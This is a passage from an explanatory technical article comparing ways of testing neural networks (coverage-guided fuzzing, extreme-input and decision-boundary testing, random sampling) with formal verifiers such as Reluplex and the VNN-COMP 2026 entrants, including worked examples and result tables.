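DeepHunter may still be worth running alongside a gradient attack, because it finds different failures. When Yang and colleagues retrained networks on images from gradient attacks, accuracy on DeepHunter's images fell. Retraining did not help even against the DeepHunter version that only adjusted pixel values. But these failures may come from the random transformations, and a version of DeepHunter without coverage feedback might find them too.

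### The time that coverage takes

Coverage-guided testing takes more computing time per test than random testing, because the tool measures coverage after every test. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) compares random and coverage-guided changes to text. In a classification task, random changes produced 1,589 adversarial examples from 10,000 inputs, and coverage guidance increased that share. For text generation, the paper uses BLEU, a score for how closely the output matches a reference text. Random changes lowered BLEU by 7.11%, and the best combination of three coverage criteria lowered it by 10.65%.

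The guided runs also took longer, so random search could have tried more inputs in the same time. According to the paper, the guided changes lowered BLEU more because they disrupted the meaning of the text more. That makes the result harder to interpret, because a model should give a different answer when the meaning of its input changes.

Searches designed to reach higher coverage can take much longer. In *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), the slowest search took nearly 800 minutes on VGG19, a large image classifier. TensorFuzz and DeepHunter were the fastest tools because they change inputs at random, but they increased coverage less.

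It is not clear that the extra time leads to better tests. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) combined seven coverage criteria with three rules for choosing which image to change next, and ran each combination for 15,000 iterations on four image datasets. A failure was a wrong label after a realistic change such as fog, rain or blur. The fastest criterion, which measures how far a test lies from the centre of its class in the network's final layer, took 128 minutes on average, compared with 52.5 hours for k-multisection coverage.

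Despite this difference, the criteria produced similar results. Networks retrained on the failures became much more accurate on new images with the same kinds of change, and no criterion was consistently best. The random image changes may therefore account for most of the improvement, with any reasonable criterion selecting images well enough. Vekariya and colleagues could not check this because all 21 of their combinations used coverage guidance.

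The rule for choosing images made a larger difference. Only 7% of the starting images led to a failure with TensorFuzz's rule, which favours recently added images. The share rose to 65% with DeepHunter's rule, which favours images that the tool has changed less often, and to 78% with a simple cap on how often the tool could use each starting image. Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to a coverage criterion could therefore come from how a tool spreads its effort among images.

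### Equal budgets and a direct measure of failure

Many fuzzers reward coverage and failures together, so their results cannot show which reward matters. For example, the baseline algorithm in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) keeps an input if it increases neuron coverage or breaks the required property. To separate the effects of the two rewards, an experimenter has to change only the feedback.

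Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners*, come closest to doing so. They tested systems in which a neural network recognises digits or objects and a reasoning component uses the results, for example to solve a Sudoku puzzle from images of digits. For each of nine combinations of system and task, every method started from the same 20 correctly solved inputs, made the same kinds of change, and could test 256 changed inputs per starting input. A failure was a wrong answer after a change that left the correct answer the same.

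In each round, each method chose eight inputs to develop further, and the random baseline chose them at random. Random search could therefore also build up many small changes. The original TensorFuzz experiment lacked this control, which made it harder to interpret. An adapted version of TensorFuzz's feedback still found about 2.25 times as many failures per unit of time as random search, which suggests that looking for new neuron values helps beyond the benefit of building up changes.

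Wen and colleagues' own method did better. It ranks inputs by five signals, including the network's uncertainty and how far an input's internal values are from those of inputs chosen earlier. The standard version gives the most weight to how close the system is to a wrong answer, which is much the same score that multilevel splitting can use for a classifier. This version beat random search in all nine combinations, by up to 19 percentage points.

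Two versions that adjust the weights found failures in about 16% of their tests, compared with 6.06% for TensorFuzz, the best of the methods adapted from neural network fuzzers. TensorFuzz also took slightly longer. The adjusted versions' failure rate was about 2.7 times TensorFuzz's, or about 1.9 times when near-identical failures count only once. In addition to the 256 tests per input, the adjusted versions used earlier runs with known failures to learn their weights.

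The method uses no gradients, so its improvement over random search must come from its other signals. Closeness to a wrong answer is a plausible main cause, but Wen and colleagues found that the most useful signal varied by task.

None of these equal-budget comparisons includes a constraint solver, but a rough calculation shows how well one would have to perform. In the DeepConcolic tutorial described earlier, linear programming calls took up to 90 seconds each on average. If the same computer could run the network on 1,000 images a second, random search could test 90,000 images during one 90-second call. By the 3/n rule, those tests would have at least a 95% chance of finding any failure that affects more than about one in 30,000 random inputs. The solver would have to find failures rarer than that, or find failures on nearly every call, to justify its running time.

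## Experiments that aim at edges and decision boundaries

Some tests directly target unusual inputs instead of relying on coverage or random changes to find them. They may look for extreme input values, extreme values inside the network, or inputs at which the network's answer changes. The failures they find matter most if such inputs could occur in use and a person would agree that the output is wrong.

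### Extreme values in the input

Mortality prediction models use vital signs and other measurements to estimate a patient's risk of dying, and they should warn doctors when those values become highly abnormal. Pias, Afrose and colleagues tested whether they do in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*. Models of in-hospital mortality failed to recognise 66% of the cases with critically abnormal vital signs and other indicators of severe decline, according to *AI models struggle to detect patient deterioration* in Becker's Hospital Review. TechTarget reports that the models raised no alert for very slow breathing or low blood sugar, and that they overestimated moderate injuries and underestimated severe ones.

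These failures could occur in use, because patients with such values do arrive in intensive care. The tester also has a good oracle, because it is medical knowledge that dangerously slow breathing should raise the predicted risk, even if no patient in the records had that exact combination of values. Virginia Tech's *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025) therefore recommends checking such models with "test patients" and concludes that patient data alone is not enough to train them.

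Very large numbers are another kind of extreme input. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school arithmetic problems. They replaced the numbers with random ones from six ranges but kept the steps needed to solve each problem the same. The first range kept the number of digits the same, and the sixth ran from one million to ten million. In the most extreme version of one problem, a teacher gives 3,124,213 dance classes every weekday instead of the original 5.

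Shrestha and colleagues distinguished reasoning errors from arithmetic errors by having the language model GPT-4o turn the steps of each wrong answer into a short program, which they ran. If the program gave the correct result, they attributed the error to a miscalculated or miscopied number. Otherwise, they classified it as a logical error. They checked 200 of these classifications by hand and found 197 correct.

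They tested nine language models on 5,000 problems per range. Logical errors rose from the first range to the sixth by 14 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B, the worst affected model, by 10 for WizardMath 7B, and by about 4 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o, one of the most advanced models at the time, showed almost no increase, so newer models may well not have this weakness.

The models also fail on numbers more realistic than three million dance classes a day. Most of the increase in errors had generally appeared by the third range, 1,000 to 10,000, which includes ordinary rents and salaries. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few numbers of this size in training, since 94.9% of the numbers in GSM8K are below 1,000. If so, the relevant edge is that of the training data, which lies well inside the permitted range. Size doesn't explain all the errors. Gemma 2 2B's logical error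 rate rose by 6 points even when the new numbers had the same length as the old ones, possibly because the model had seen the original problems in training.

Uniform random sampling would probably have found both weaknesses. Of the whole numbers from 1 to 10 million, 90% are at least one million and 99.99% are at least 1,000. Likewise, drawing a breathing rate uniformly from its possible range should produce dangerously low values much more often than picking past patients at random. Testing extremes therefore has an advantage here only over tests that resemble the training data.

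For images, the extreme values are fully black and fully white pixels. Downing and Bultan's sampler comes close to testing them, because it moves out-of-range pixels to the nearest limit. On LeNet1, it found more than twice as many misclassified images as a version that discarded any image with an out-of-range pixel. It also found 56 different confusions, such as a 4 read as a 9, while the discarding version found 20. But the discarding version threw away 98.5% of its digit images, so the first version may have done better simply because it wasted less time. A fair test of extreme pixel values would compare equal numbers of images from each version.

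### Values beyond a neuron's training range

Ma and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples push neurons past the limits recorded on the training data. They used three small digit classifiers (LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5) and two large networks for ImageNet photographs, VGG-19 with 16,168 neurons and ResNet-50 with 94,059. For each network they measured the coverage of ordinary test images, then added an equal number of images from one attack and measured coverage again.

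The four attacks were FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM), the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), and the Carlini/Wagner attack (CW). BIM repeats FGSM's single step several times with smaller changes. JSMA changes selected pixels to raise the score of a chosen wrong label, and CW searches for a very small change that produces a wrong label. JSMA could not run on the two large networks.

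In the table, the first number in each cell is neuron boundary coverage and the second is strong neuron activation coverage, which counts only upper limits. All numbers are percentages.

| Network | Ordinary tests | With FGSM | With BIM | With JSMA | With CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 43.3 / 38.5 | 47.1 / 42.3 | 49.0 / 46.2 | 46.2 / 42.3 | 44.2 / 40.4 |
| LeNet-4 | 9.1 / 13.5 | 12.2 / 16.2 | 13.9 / 18.9 | 16.2 / 27.7 | 10.5 / 13.5 |
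| LeNet-5 | 8.6 / 14.9 | 10.5 / 16.4 | 11.6 / 20.2 | 13.4 / 23.5 | 9.1 / 14.9 |
| VGG-19 | 2.8 / 4.6 | 8.7 / 10.5 | 7.4 / 9.8 | – | 2.9 / 4.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.1 / 4.7 | 6.9 / 7.0 | 11.5 / 13.1 | – | 4.7 / 5.4 |

The two large networks had the largest relative increases. BIM raised ResNet-50's boundary coverage from 4.1% to 11.5%, which the paper calls a 280% increase, but 11.5 is 2.8 times 4.1, so the increase is 180%. Neuron coverage barely differed between ordinary and adversarial tests at any of the four thresholds Ma and colleagues tried, so the range-based criteria detect a difference that neuron coverage mostly misses.

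Part of the increase comes from the design of the experiment, because adding tests can never lower coverage. Another 10,000 ordinary digit images might also have crossed some new limits. Ma and colleagues did not run that control, or one that added images with equally large random noise.

The CW results suggest that the size of the change matters more than the wrong label. CW images are also designed to be misclassified, but adding them did not change strong activation coverage on LeNet-4 or LeNet-5. Ma and colleagues think CW's smaller changes may disturb the network less. Even images from the other attacks rarely went far beyond the limits on LeNet-4. When Ma and colleagues widened each limit by one standard deviation, ordinary tests crossed one of the 296 limits. JSMA images crossed two more, and images from the other three attacks crossed none.

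Another limitation is that the experiment starts with images made to cause failures and shows that some of them produce unusual neuron values. A tester who aims for unusual values needs to know the reverse, which is how often those values come with a failure.

In a made-up example, 100 of 100,000 inputs cause failures, and 60 of those 100 push a neuron past its limit. If 6% of the harmless inputs do the same, about 6,050 inputs cross a limit and only 1% of them fail. That is still ten times the overall failure rate, so targeting the limits would help. If 60% of the harmless inputs cross a limit, targeting the limits is no better than picking inputs at random. Ma and colleagues report coverage figures that do not distinguish between these cases, and they caution that higher coverage need not reveal new defects.

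DeepConcolic's runs for boundary coverage used the right approach, aiming for the limits and then counting adversarial examples, but they had no random baseline.

### Pairs on either side of a decision boundary

Finding a decision boundary takes few runs of a network. A tester can take a picture of a 5 and a picture of a 6 that the network labels correctly, and blend them in different proportions. The label has to change somewhere between the two. Checking the halfway blend shows which half contains a change, and after 20 halvings the tester knows its position to within about a millionth of the distance between the pictures. By trying blends at random, the tester would need about 500,000 tests on average to land that close.

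But a blend of two digits looks like a double exposure, not like something a person would write. Finding realistic inputs near the boundary is the difficult part.

*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) introduced DeepJanus, a tool that looks for pairs of similar inputs that the network treats differently. DeepJanus turns an MNIST digit into smooth curves and moves the points that control their shape, so the result still resembles handwriting. For each image in a pair, it takes the network's confidence in the correct label and subtracts its highest confidence in any other label. The result is positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one, so the product of the two results is negative when exactly one of the images is misclassified.

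An evolutionary search reduces this product by repeatedly changing candidates and keeping the best. It also rewards pairs whose members are similar to each other but that differ from pairs it has already found. In early trials without this reward for variety, the search covered only a tiny part of the boundary.

Riccio and Tonella also tested a simulated car that steers by camera. DeepJanus changes the shape of the road, and a failure occurs when the car leaves its lane. They trained a good and a poor version of both the digit classifier and the driving model. The good classifier was 99.11% accurate and the poor one 84.34%. The good driving model was trained on 30 varied roads and the poor one on a single wavy road.

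They then checked whether the failures were valid. For digits, an online worker had to recognise the original digit in the misclassified image. For roads, no bend could have a radius under 47 feet, the minimum American highway guidelines recommend at the car's speed of 15 mph.

| System | Failures checked | Valid failures |
|---|---|---|
| Good digit classifier | 90 | 69 (77%) |
| Poor digit classifier | 90 | 82 (91%) |
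| Good car | 142 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Poor car | 229 | 56 (24%) |

DeepJanus therefore found 69 digits that a person could read but that a 99% accurate classifier misclassified. However, only one worker judged each image, and the workers who recognised the good classifier's failures had an average confidence of only 0.46 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.52 for the poor classifier. The good car's only valid failure was on a road whose tightest bend met the guideline by less than five inches. Some real roads have tighter bends than guidelines recommend, so a few of the 141 "invalid" roads might still matter in practice.

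The baseline was DLFuzz, which uses gradients to change individual pixels. Riccio and Tonella compared it with DeepJanus only on digits, because DLFuzz cannot test a car over a whole drive. DLFuzz's images looked like blurred, noisy copies of the originals and stayed closer to a standard printed 5 than DeepJanus's did. Riccio and Tonella did not measure failures found per minute. They also did not test a version of DeepJanus that moved the control points at random, so the value of the search itself remains unknown.

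### Mixing two classes with an image generator

*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) presents Mimicry, a tool that mixes images inside a generator instead of blending their pixels. The generator is a StyleGAN, a neural network that produces realistic images from several layers of numerical settings. The first layers mostly control shape, the middle ones texture, and the last ones colour.

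A search for a boundary image goes like this:

1. Generate an image of the chosen class, say a 5, that the classifier labels correctly.
2. Find the classifier's second most likely label, say 6, and generate an image of that class.
3. Mix the two images' settings, with a separate proportion for each layer.
4. Run the classifier on the mixed image and adjust the proportions to bring the two probabilities closer together.

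The score for a mixed image is the difference between the two probabilities divided by their sum. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 give 0.33, and equal probabilities give zero. The search can switch to another target class if its boundary is closer, and it also favours mixtures that differ from earlier ones.

Weißl and colleagues tested classifiers for five datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10, and ten classes from ImageNet. Mimicry could run the classifier up to 15,000 times for each boundary image and produced ten images per class. They compared it with two baselines, DeepJanus, which works only on the first three datasets, and Sinvad, which adds random noise to the settings of a simpler image generator.

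Mimicry's images were significantly closer to an even split between two labels in every comparison except the one with Sinvad on MNIST. In the 2025 journal version, Weißl and colleagues report that the images were up to 25 times closer. Mimicry's images also stayed on the intended boundary more reliably. On ImageNet, the original class dropped out of the top two labels for 7% of Mimicry's images, compared with 59% of Sinvad's.

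Mimicry took much longer than Sinvad for the same number of classifier runs. Per 15,000 runs, Mimicry took 79 seconds on MNIST and Sinvad took about 3. On ImageNet, Mimicry took 413 seconds and Sinvad took 8. Sinvad could therefore have made many more attempts in the same time.

The experiment did not compare Mimicry with random mixtures from the same generator. It also measured closeness to the boundary rather than the number of wrong labels, and an image just before the boundary is still labeled correctly. It therefore shows that Mimicry is good at reaching boundaries, but not that it finds failures faster than random sampling.

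About 20 people per dataset judged ten images from each tool and selected every class they recognised. On MNIST, they recognised at least one class in 96.5% of judgements for Mimicry, 83% for DeepJanus and 79% for Sinvad. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 80.3% for Mimicry and 58.9% for Sinvad. On ImageNet, they were 71.1% for Mimicry and 70.7% for Sinvad.

### When the right answer is unclear

The main objection to testing at decision boundaries is that the inputs found there may be ambiguous. If a drawing looks half like a 5 and half like a 6, neither label is clearly wrong. Any classifier that can give both labels must switch between them somewhere, so finding where it switches does not by itself reveal a fault.

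Riccio and Tonella reply that the test concerns where the network switches relative to human judgement. For example, suppose a series of drawings changes gradually from a clear 5 at position 0 to a clear 6 at position 1. People agree on 5 up to 0.4 and on 6 from 0.6, and disagree in between. A network that switches from 5 to 6 at 0.5 makes no mistake that people would agree on, but one that switches at 0.3 mislabels every drawing from there to 0.4.

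The DeepJanus results fit this reply. In another survey, two people compared each pair of inputs, in which one input came from the good system's boundary and the other from the poor system's. Both people found the poor classifier's image easier to recognise in 77 pairs of digits, and the good classifier's image easier in 4. The numbers for roads were 79 and 9. The good systems therefore tended to fail on inputs that people also found harder.

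Weißl and colleagues' survey provides a more direct check, because the classifier is nearly undecided on Mimicry's images. The table shows how often people recognised the original class and the target class in those images.

| Dataset | Original class | Target class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.0% | 42.2% |
| FashionMNIST | 41.7% | 28.0% |
| SVHN | 24.0% | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 8.9% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 18.8% | 6.4% |

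On MNIST, people were split almost evenly, much like the classifier, so many of these images may be ambiguous. On CIFAR-10, people chose the original class about five times as often as the target. This suggests that the classifier's boundary often lies too far inside the original class, which would be a fault. On ImageNet, people mostly recognised neither class. Weißl and colleagues explain that mixing two objects can create something unfamiliar. Sinvad did slightly better on ImageNet because it mainly blurred real photographs, which left enough detail to recognise.

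These averages can hide errors. If everyone saw a clear 5 in half of the images and a clear 6 in the other half, the table would show an even split, although the classifier was wrongly undecided about every image. Showing the votes for each image would settle this, but only roughly, because when opinion is evenly divided, the share in a sample of 20 people is typically off by about 11 percentage points. A computer can therefore locate the network's boundary far more precisely than a survey can locate the human one. In the series of drawings, a boundary search could find a switch at 0.399, but people could not say whether that was too early.

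Testers can exclude ambiguous images automatically when they cannot ask people about every image. Downing and Bultan allow changes up to a fixed distance around each of 1,000 correctly labelled images. If a new image is within that distance of two of these images with different labels, they treat it as ambiguous and do not count it as a failure. At the larger distances they used for this check, the rule removed 279 of 15,573 reported failures for LeNet1 (1.8%) and 184 of 5,158 for a CIFAR-10 network (3.6%). The rule probably misses some ambiguous images, because an image can be unclear without being close to two known examples.

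Downing and Bultan also ran their random sampler against DeepConcolic for ten hours, using the same digit classifier and the same 100 starting images. DeepConcolic aimed for neuron coverage and could make larger overall changes to the images. It also counted any two nearby inputs with different labels as a failure, even if a reasonable boundary separated them. Even with these advantages, DeepConcolic found fewer failures than the random sampler.

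## What exhaustive solvers find and rule out

In the three-neuron network from earlier, a solver could check all four possible activation patterns and either find an unsafe output or prove that there was none. A neural network verifier is meant to do the same for larger networks without listing every pattern. The engineer writes a property, such as "for every input in this range, the output stays below 0.5", and the verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input that breaks the property. A run can end with a counterexample or a proof that none exists, or it can run out of time without finding either.

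### Reluplex: repair first, split later

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) adapts simplex, the standard method for solving linear programs. Simplex starts with values that violate some constraints and fixes the violations one at a time. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for its weighted sum and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output variable to differ from the ReLU of the weighted sum.

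Their example network has one input x and two ReLUs, h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x), and its output is y = h1 + h2. The question is whether any x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All values start at zero, and the repairs go like this:

1. The output y is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. Now y no longer equals h1 + h2, so h1's output becomes 0.5.
3. That output doesn't match h1's weighted sum, which is still zero, so the sum becomes 0.5.
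4. The sum must equal x, so x becomes 0.5.
5. The weighted sum of h2 must equal −x, so it becomes −0.5. Its output stays at zero, as it should.

Every constraint now holds, so x = 0.5 is the answer. Reluplex found it without first fixing which ReLUs were on. It splits a ReLU into "on" and "off" cases only after repairing it five times.

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about real networks, with a four-hour limit per question. Reluplex answered all eight, taking 2 to 93 seconds each. Gurobi, a commercial linear programming solver, answered three, MathSAT and another SMT solver each answered two, and Z3 answered none.

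### Branch and bound

The best verifiers now use branch and bound, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In outline, it works like this:

1. From the permitted inputs, calculate a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. A ReLU whose sum cannot be negative is always on, and one whose sum cannot be positive is always off. The rest are undecided.
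2. If the bounds on the output show that the property holds, discard this branch.
3. Otherwise, try an input from the branch. If it breaks the property, stop and report it.
4. If it does not, split an undecided ReLU into on and off, and repeat the process for both branches.

When no branches remain, the property holds for every permitted input.

The three-neuron network has h1 = ReLU(x − 0.499), h2 = ReLU(x − 0.5), h3 = ReLU(x − 0.501) and y = 1000·(h1 − 2·h2 + h3), with x between 0 and 1. Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1.5.

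| Branch | Upper bound on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| all inputs | 1,000 | split h2 |
| h2 off | 1 | discard |
| h2 on | 500 | split h3 |
| h2 on, h3 off | 1 | discard |
| h2 on, h3 on | 0 | discard |

Two splits prove the property. If the limit were 0.5 instead, the verifier could not discard the branches whose bound is 1, and trying x = 0.5 would give y = 1, a counterexample.

The "h2 off" branch shows how bounds save work. With h2 off, x is at most 0.5, so h3 must be off too. h1 is at most 0.001 in this branch, so y cannot exceed 1 whether h1 is on or off. In Reluplex, which also tightens bounds as it goes, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others. For a network with 300 ReLUs, that is about 30 successive splits and at most about a billion combinations, instead of 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰).

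A solver needs fewer splits when its bounds are tighter. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) uses a network that calculates the larger of two inputs x and y, each between 0 and 1, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x). The true maximum is 1. Bounding each ReLU separately gives an upper bound of 1 + 1 = 2. Replacing the undecided ReLU(y − x) with a straight line above it, (y − x + 1)/2, gives a total of (x + y + 1)/2, which is at most 1.5.

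The choice of split also matters. Some verifiers halve the range of one input at a time. In this example, after ten halvings of x, the bound for the part next to x = 1 is still about 1.001, and further halving never brings it down to exactly 1. A single split along the line y = x, where the undecided ReLU switches, is enough, because the output is y on one side and x on the other, and neither can exceed 1.

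Hjort and Rezine built a verifier that makes such cuts and compared it with ReluVal, which halves input ranges. Their verifier needed fewer branches in 93.5% of cases. In one case it needed 64 branches, while ReluVal needed 33,000. But it was faster in only 11.6% of cases, because each cut requires calls to a linear programming solver.

### Why some networks remain out of reach

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Here the proposed solution is a counterexample, and checking it takes only one run of the network. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any of them, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all.

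The proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to find true and false values that satisfy all of them. In the network, true is 1, false is 0, and "not C" is 1 − C. The example clause becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + (1 − C)))

If A and B are 0 and C is 1, the inner sum is 0 and the clause gives 0. If at least one part of the clause is true, the sum is at least 1, the ReLU gives 0, and the clause gives 1. The network adds up the outputs of its n clauses, so its output reaches n only when all of them are true. A few extra ReLUs rule out inputs that are not close to 0 or 1. A verifier that can determine whether any input makes the output reach n therefore also determines whether the formula can be satisfied.

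This result concerns the worst case. Unless a fast method for NP-complete problems exists, every verifier will take impractically long on some networks, but many others may be easy to verify. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved all 100.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version used a table of over 2 GB to choose its advice, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Its developers tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs describe the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and its five outputs score the possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left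 or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

According to Katz and colleagues, earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if the system had passed all of them, the 3/n rule would show only that the failure rate for such encounters was below about two in a million. Katz and colleagues argue that simulations cannot prove that faulty behaviour is absent.

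Reluplex checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on dozens. Of 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 in a timeout. Reluplex proved that 42 networks never give a "clear of conflict" advisory in two kinds of encounter with an intruder directly ahead. These proofs took an average of 11 minutes per network for one kind and 5 minutes for the other. Another property took an average of 2.7 hours and about 37,000 splits per network on 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on the other four.

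The counterexamples are less impressive than the proofs. Thirty-five of the 36 violated the same property, which required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advisory when the intruder is far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so the property was too strict. The remaining counterexample showed a real disagreement with the original table, but simulations had already revealed it.

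Verifiers have since become much faster. At VNN-COMP 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances (each one property on one network) within 116 seconds per instance. They proved the property in 139 instances and found counterexamples in the other 47.

### Violations that sampling missed

ACAS Xu therefore provides no clear case of a solver finding a serious fault that large-scale simulation had missed. Plain random sampling missed some violations in the car-collision network that Webb and colleagues tested, but multilevel splitting found them without a solver. The network's other 328 properties held, which only an exact method could prove.

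VNN-COMP 2026 included a sampling tool called SobolBox, which spreads samples evenly through the permitted input range and then searches near the inputs that gave the most extreme outputs. It reports a property as proved when the sampled outputs stay well inside the limits, although this doesn't prove that all outputs do. On ACAS Xu it found 42 of the 47 counterexamples. On another benchmark, image generators with five inputs, its score sheet lists 10 counterexamples, 9 claimed proofs and 2 incorrect answers. The best verifiers found 12 counterexamples there, so SobolBox probably declared two unsafe networks safe.

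Even when only a full verifier reports a counterexample, it may have found it without splitting. SobolBox and a tool that relies on a gradient attack both missed two of the ACAS Xu counterexamples, but the competition's winner found each in under half a second. The verifier NNV took about 7.3 seconds on each, the same as on easier instances. NNV starts with a fixed number of simulations, so better-directed sampling probably found them.

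### What verifiers solve in 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. By 2026, the competition had grown to 11 teams and 24 regular benchmarks. Teams earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for an incorrect one.

The table shows the results of the winner, α,β-CROWN, on selected benchmarks. The last column shows how many counterexamples SuperSimple found. This deliberately basic tool runs a PGD attack, then calculates bounds once without splitting.

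| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time limit | Instances | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsolved | SuperSimple's counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 38 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 | 662 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 100 s | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 | 35 |
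| VGG16 (photographs) | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | no result |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 | no result |
| SoundnessBench (hidden counterexamples) | 1.7 million | 150 s on average | 60 | 14 | 45 | 1* | 0 |
| All 24 regular benchmarks | | | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 | 1,007 |

\* an incorrect answer

The winner proved 59% of all instances, found counterexamples for 35% and left 6% unsolved. The safeNLP benchmark makes up almost a third of the instances and is easy for the best tools. Without it, the shares are 68% proved, 23% with counterexamples and 9% unsolved.

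Difficulty depends on the number of undecided ReLUs as well as on network size. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, and the winner proved all 18 of its properties. Some of them let only one pixel vary, which leaves few ReLUs undecided. Another benchmark rewrites existing networks so that they compute the same outputs but have more undecided ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to prove.

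Training also affects how hard a network is to verify. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method designed to make verification easier, then ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Only 5% timed out, although the share reached 14% for one network. This training also lowers accuracy. The two networks trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 per pixel classified only about 57% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly.

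### How much a quick attack finds

SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but proved only 544 properties, 27% as many. The extra techniques in a full verifier therefore help much more with proving properties than with finding counterexamples.

Of the 175 counterexamples in the gap, 95 come from six benchmarks for which SuperSimple has no results, possibly because it could not process those networks. Another 45 come from SoundnessBench, whose designers hid counterexamples from gradient attacks, and 16 from the 3-SAT networks. Only 19 come from the other benchmarks, including 9 from ACAS Xu. On eight benchmarks, including CIFAR-100 and safeNLP, SuperSimple found the same number of counterexamples as the winner.

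Full verifiers often run their own attack or sampling stage before splitting. Ladner and colleagues do not report which stage found each counterexample, so splitting may have found even fewer than these gaps suggest.

The 200 vision transformer instances exclude every image for which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts found an adversarial example. No verifier in the competition found a counterexample among these instances. The attack may still have missed some, since the winning verifier left 77 instances unsolved.

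SoundnessBench shows that gradient attacks can fail completely, but the counterexamples in its networks are artificial. Networks like these could still matter if someone deliberately built a hidden fault into one.

### Properties that fit in a formula

A verifier needs the property written as a formula about the network's inputs and outputs. Such a formula is hard to write for images and rarely possible for open-ended tasks. One workaround uses a second network as part of the specification. In the image-generator benchmark, one network draws a road scene with a car at a chosen distance, another estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the two distances agree. This reduces thousands of pixels to five inputs. However, the proof covers only scenes the generator can draw, and it doesn't establish that the car looks the right distance away to a person.

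### Exact arithmetic and rounded arithmetic

Many verifiers model a network's calculations with exact real numbers, but computers round. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right on an ordinary computer gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding the last two first gives 0.6. An output very close to a limit can therefore cross it on one machine and not on another.

Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this could make two contradictory answers correct, since a property might hold exactly but fail within the tolerance. In 2026 the organisers ran each reported input through one fixed version of the software and required the input to meet its conditions exactly. If the output broke the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but its answer did not overrule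 another tool's proof.

The verifier's own calculations also involve rounding. Reluplex measures its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrects it if it is too large, but Katz and colleagues do not claim that this guarantees a correct answer. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, is designed to account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Programming mistakes in verifiers are a more visible problem. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and another verifier, nnenum, gave 58. The winner gave one such answer, and Vibecheck, which came second and which researchers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, gave none.

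The competition can miss false proofs because it counts a claimed proof as correct unless another tool produces a counterexample. The verifier ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, while no other tool claimed more than 123. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, so those 200 proofs need an independent check. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

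### Transformers

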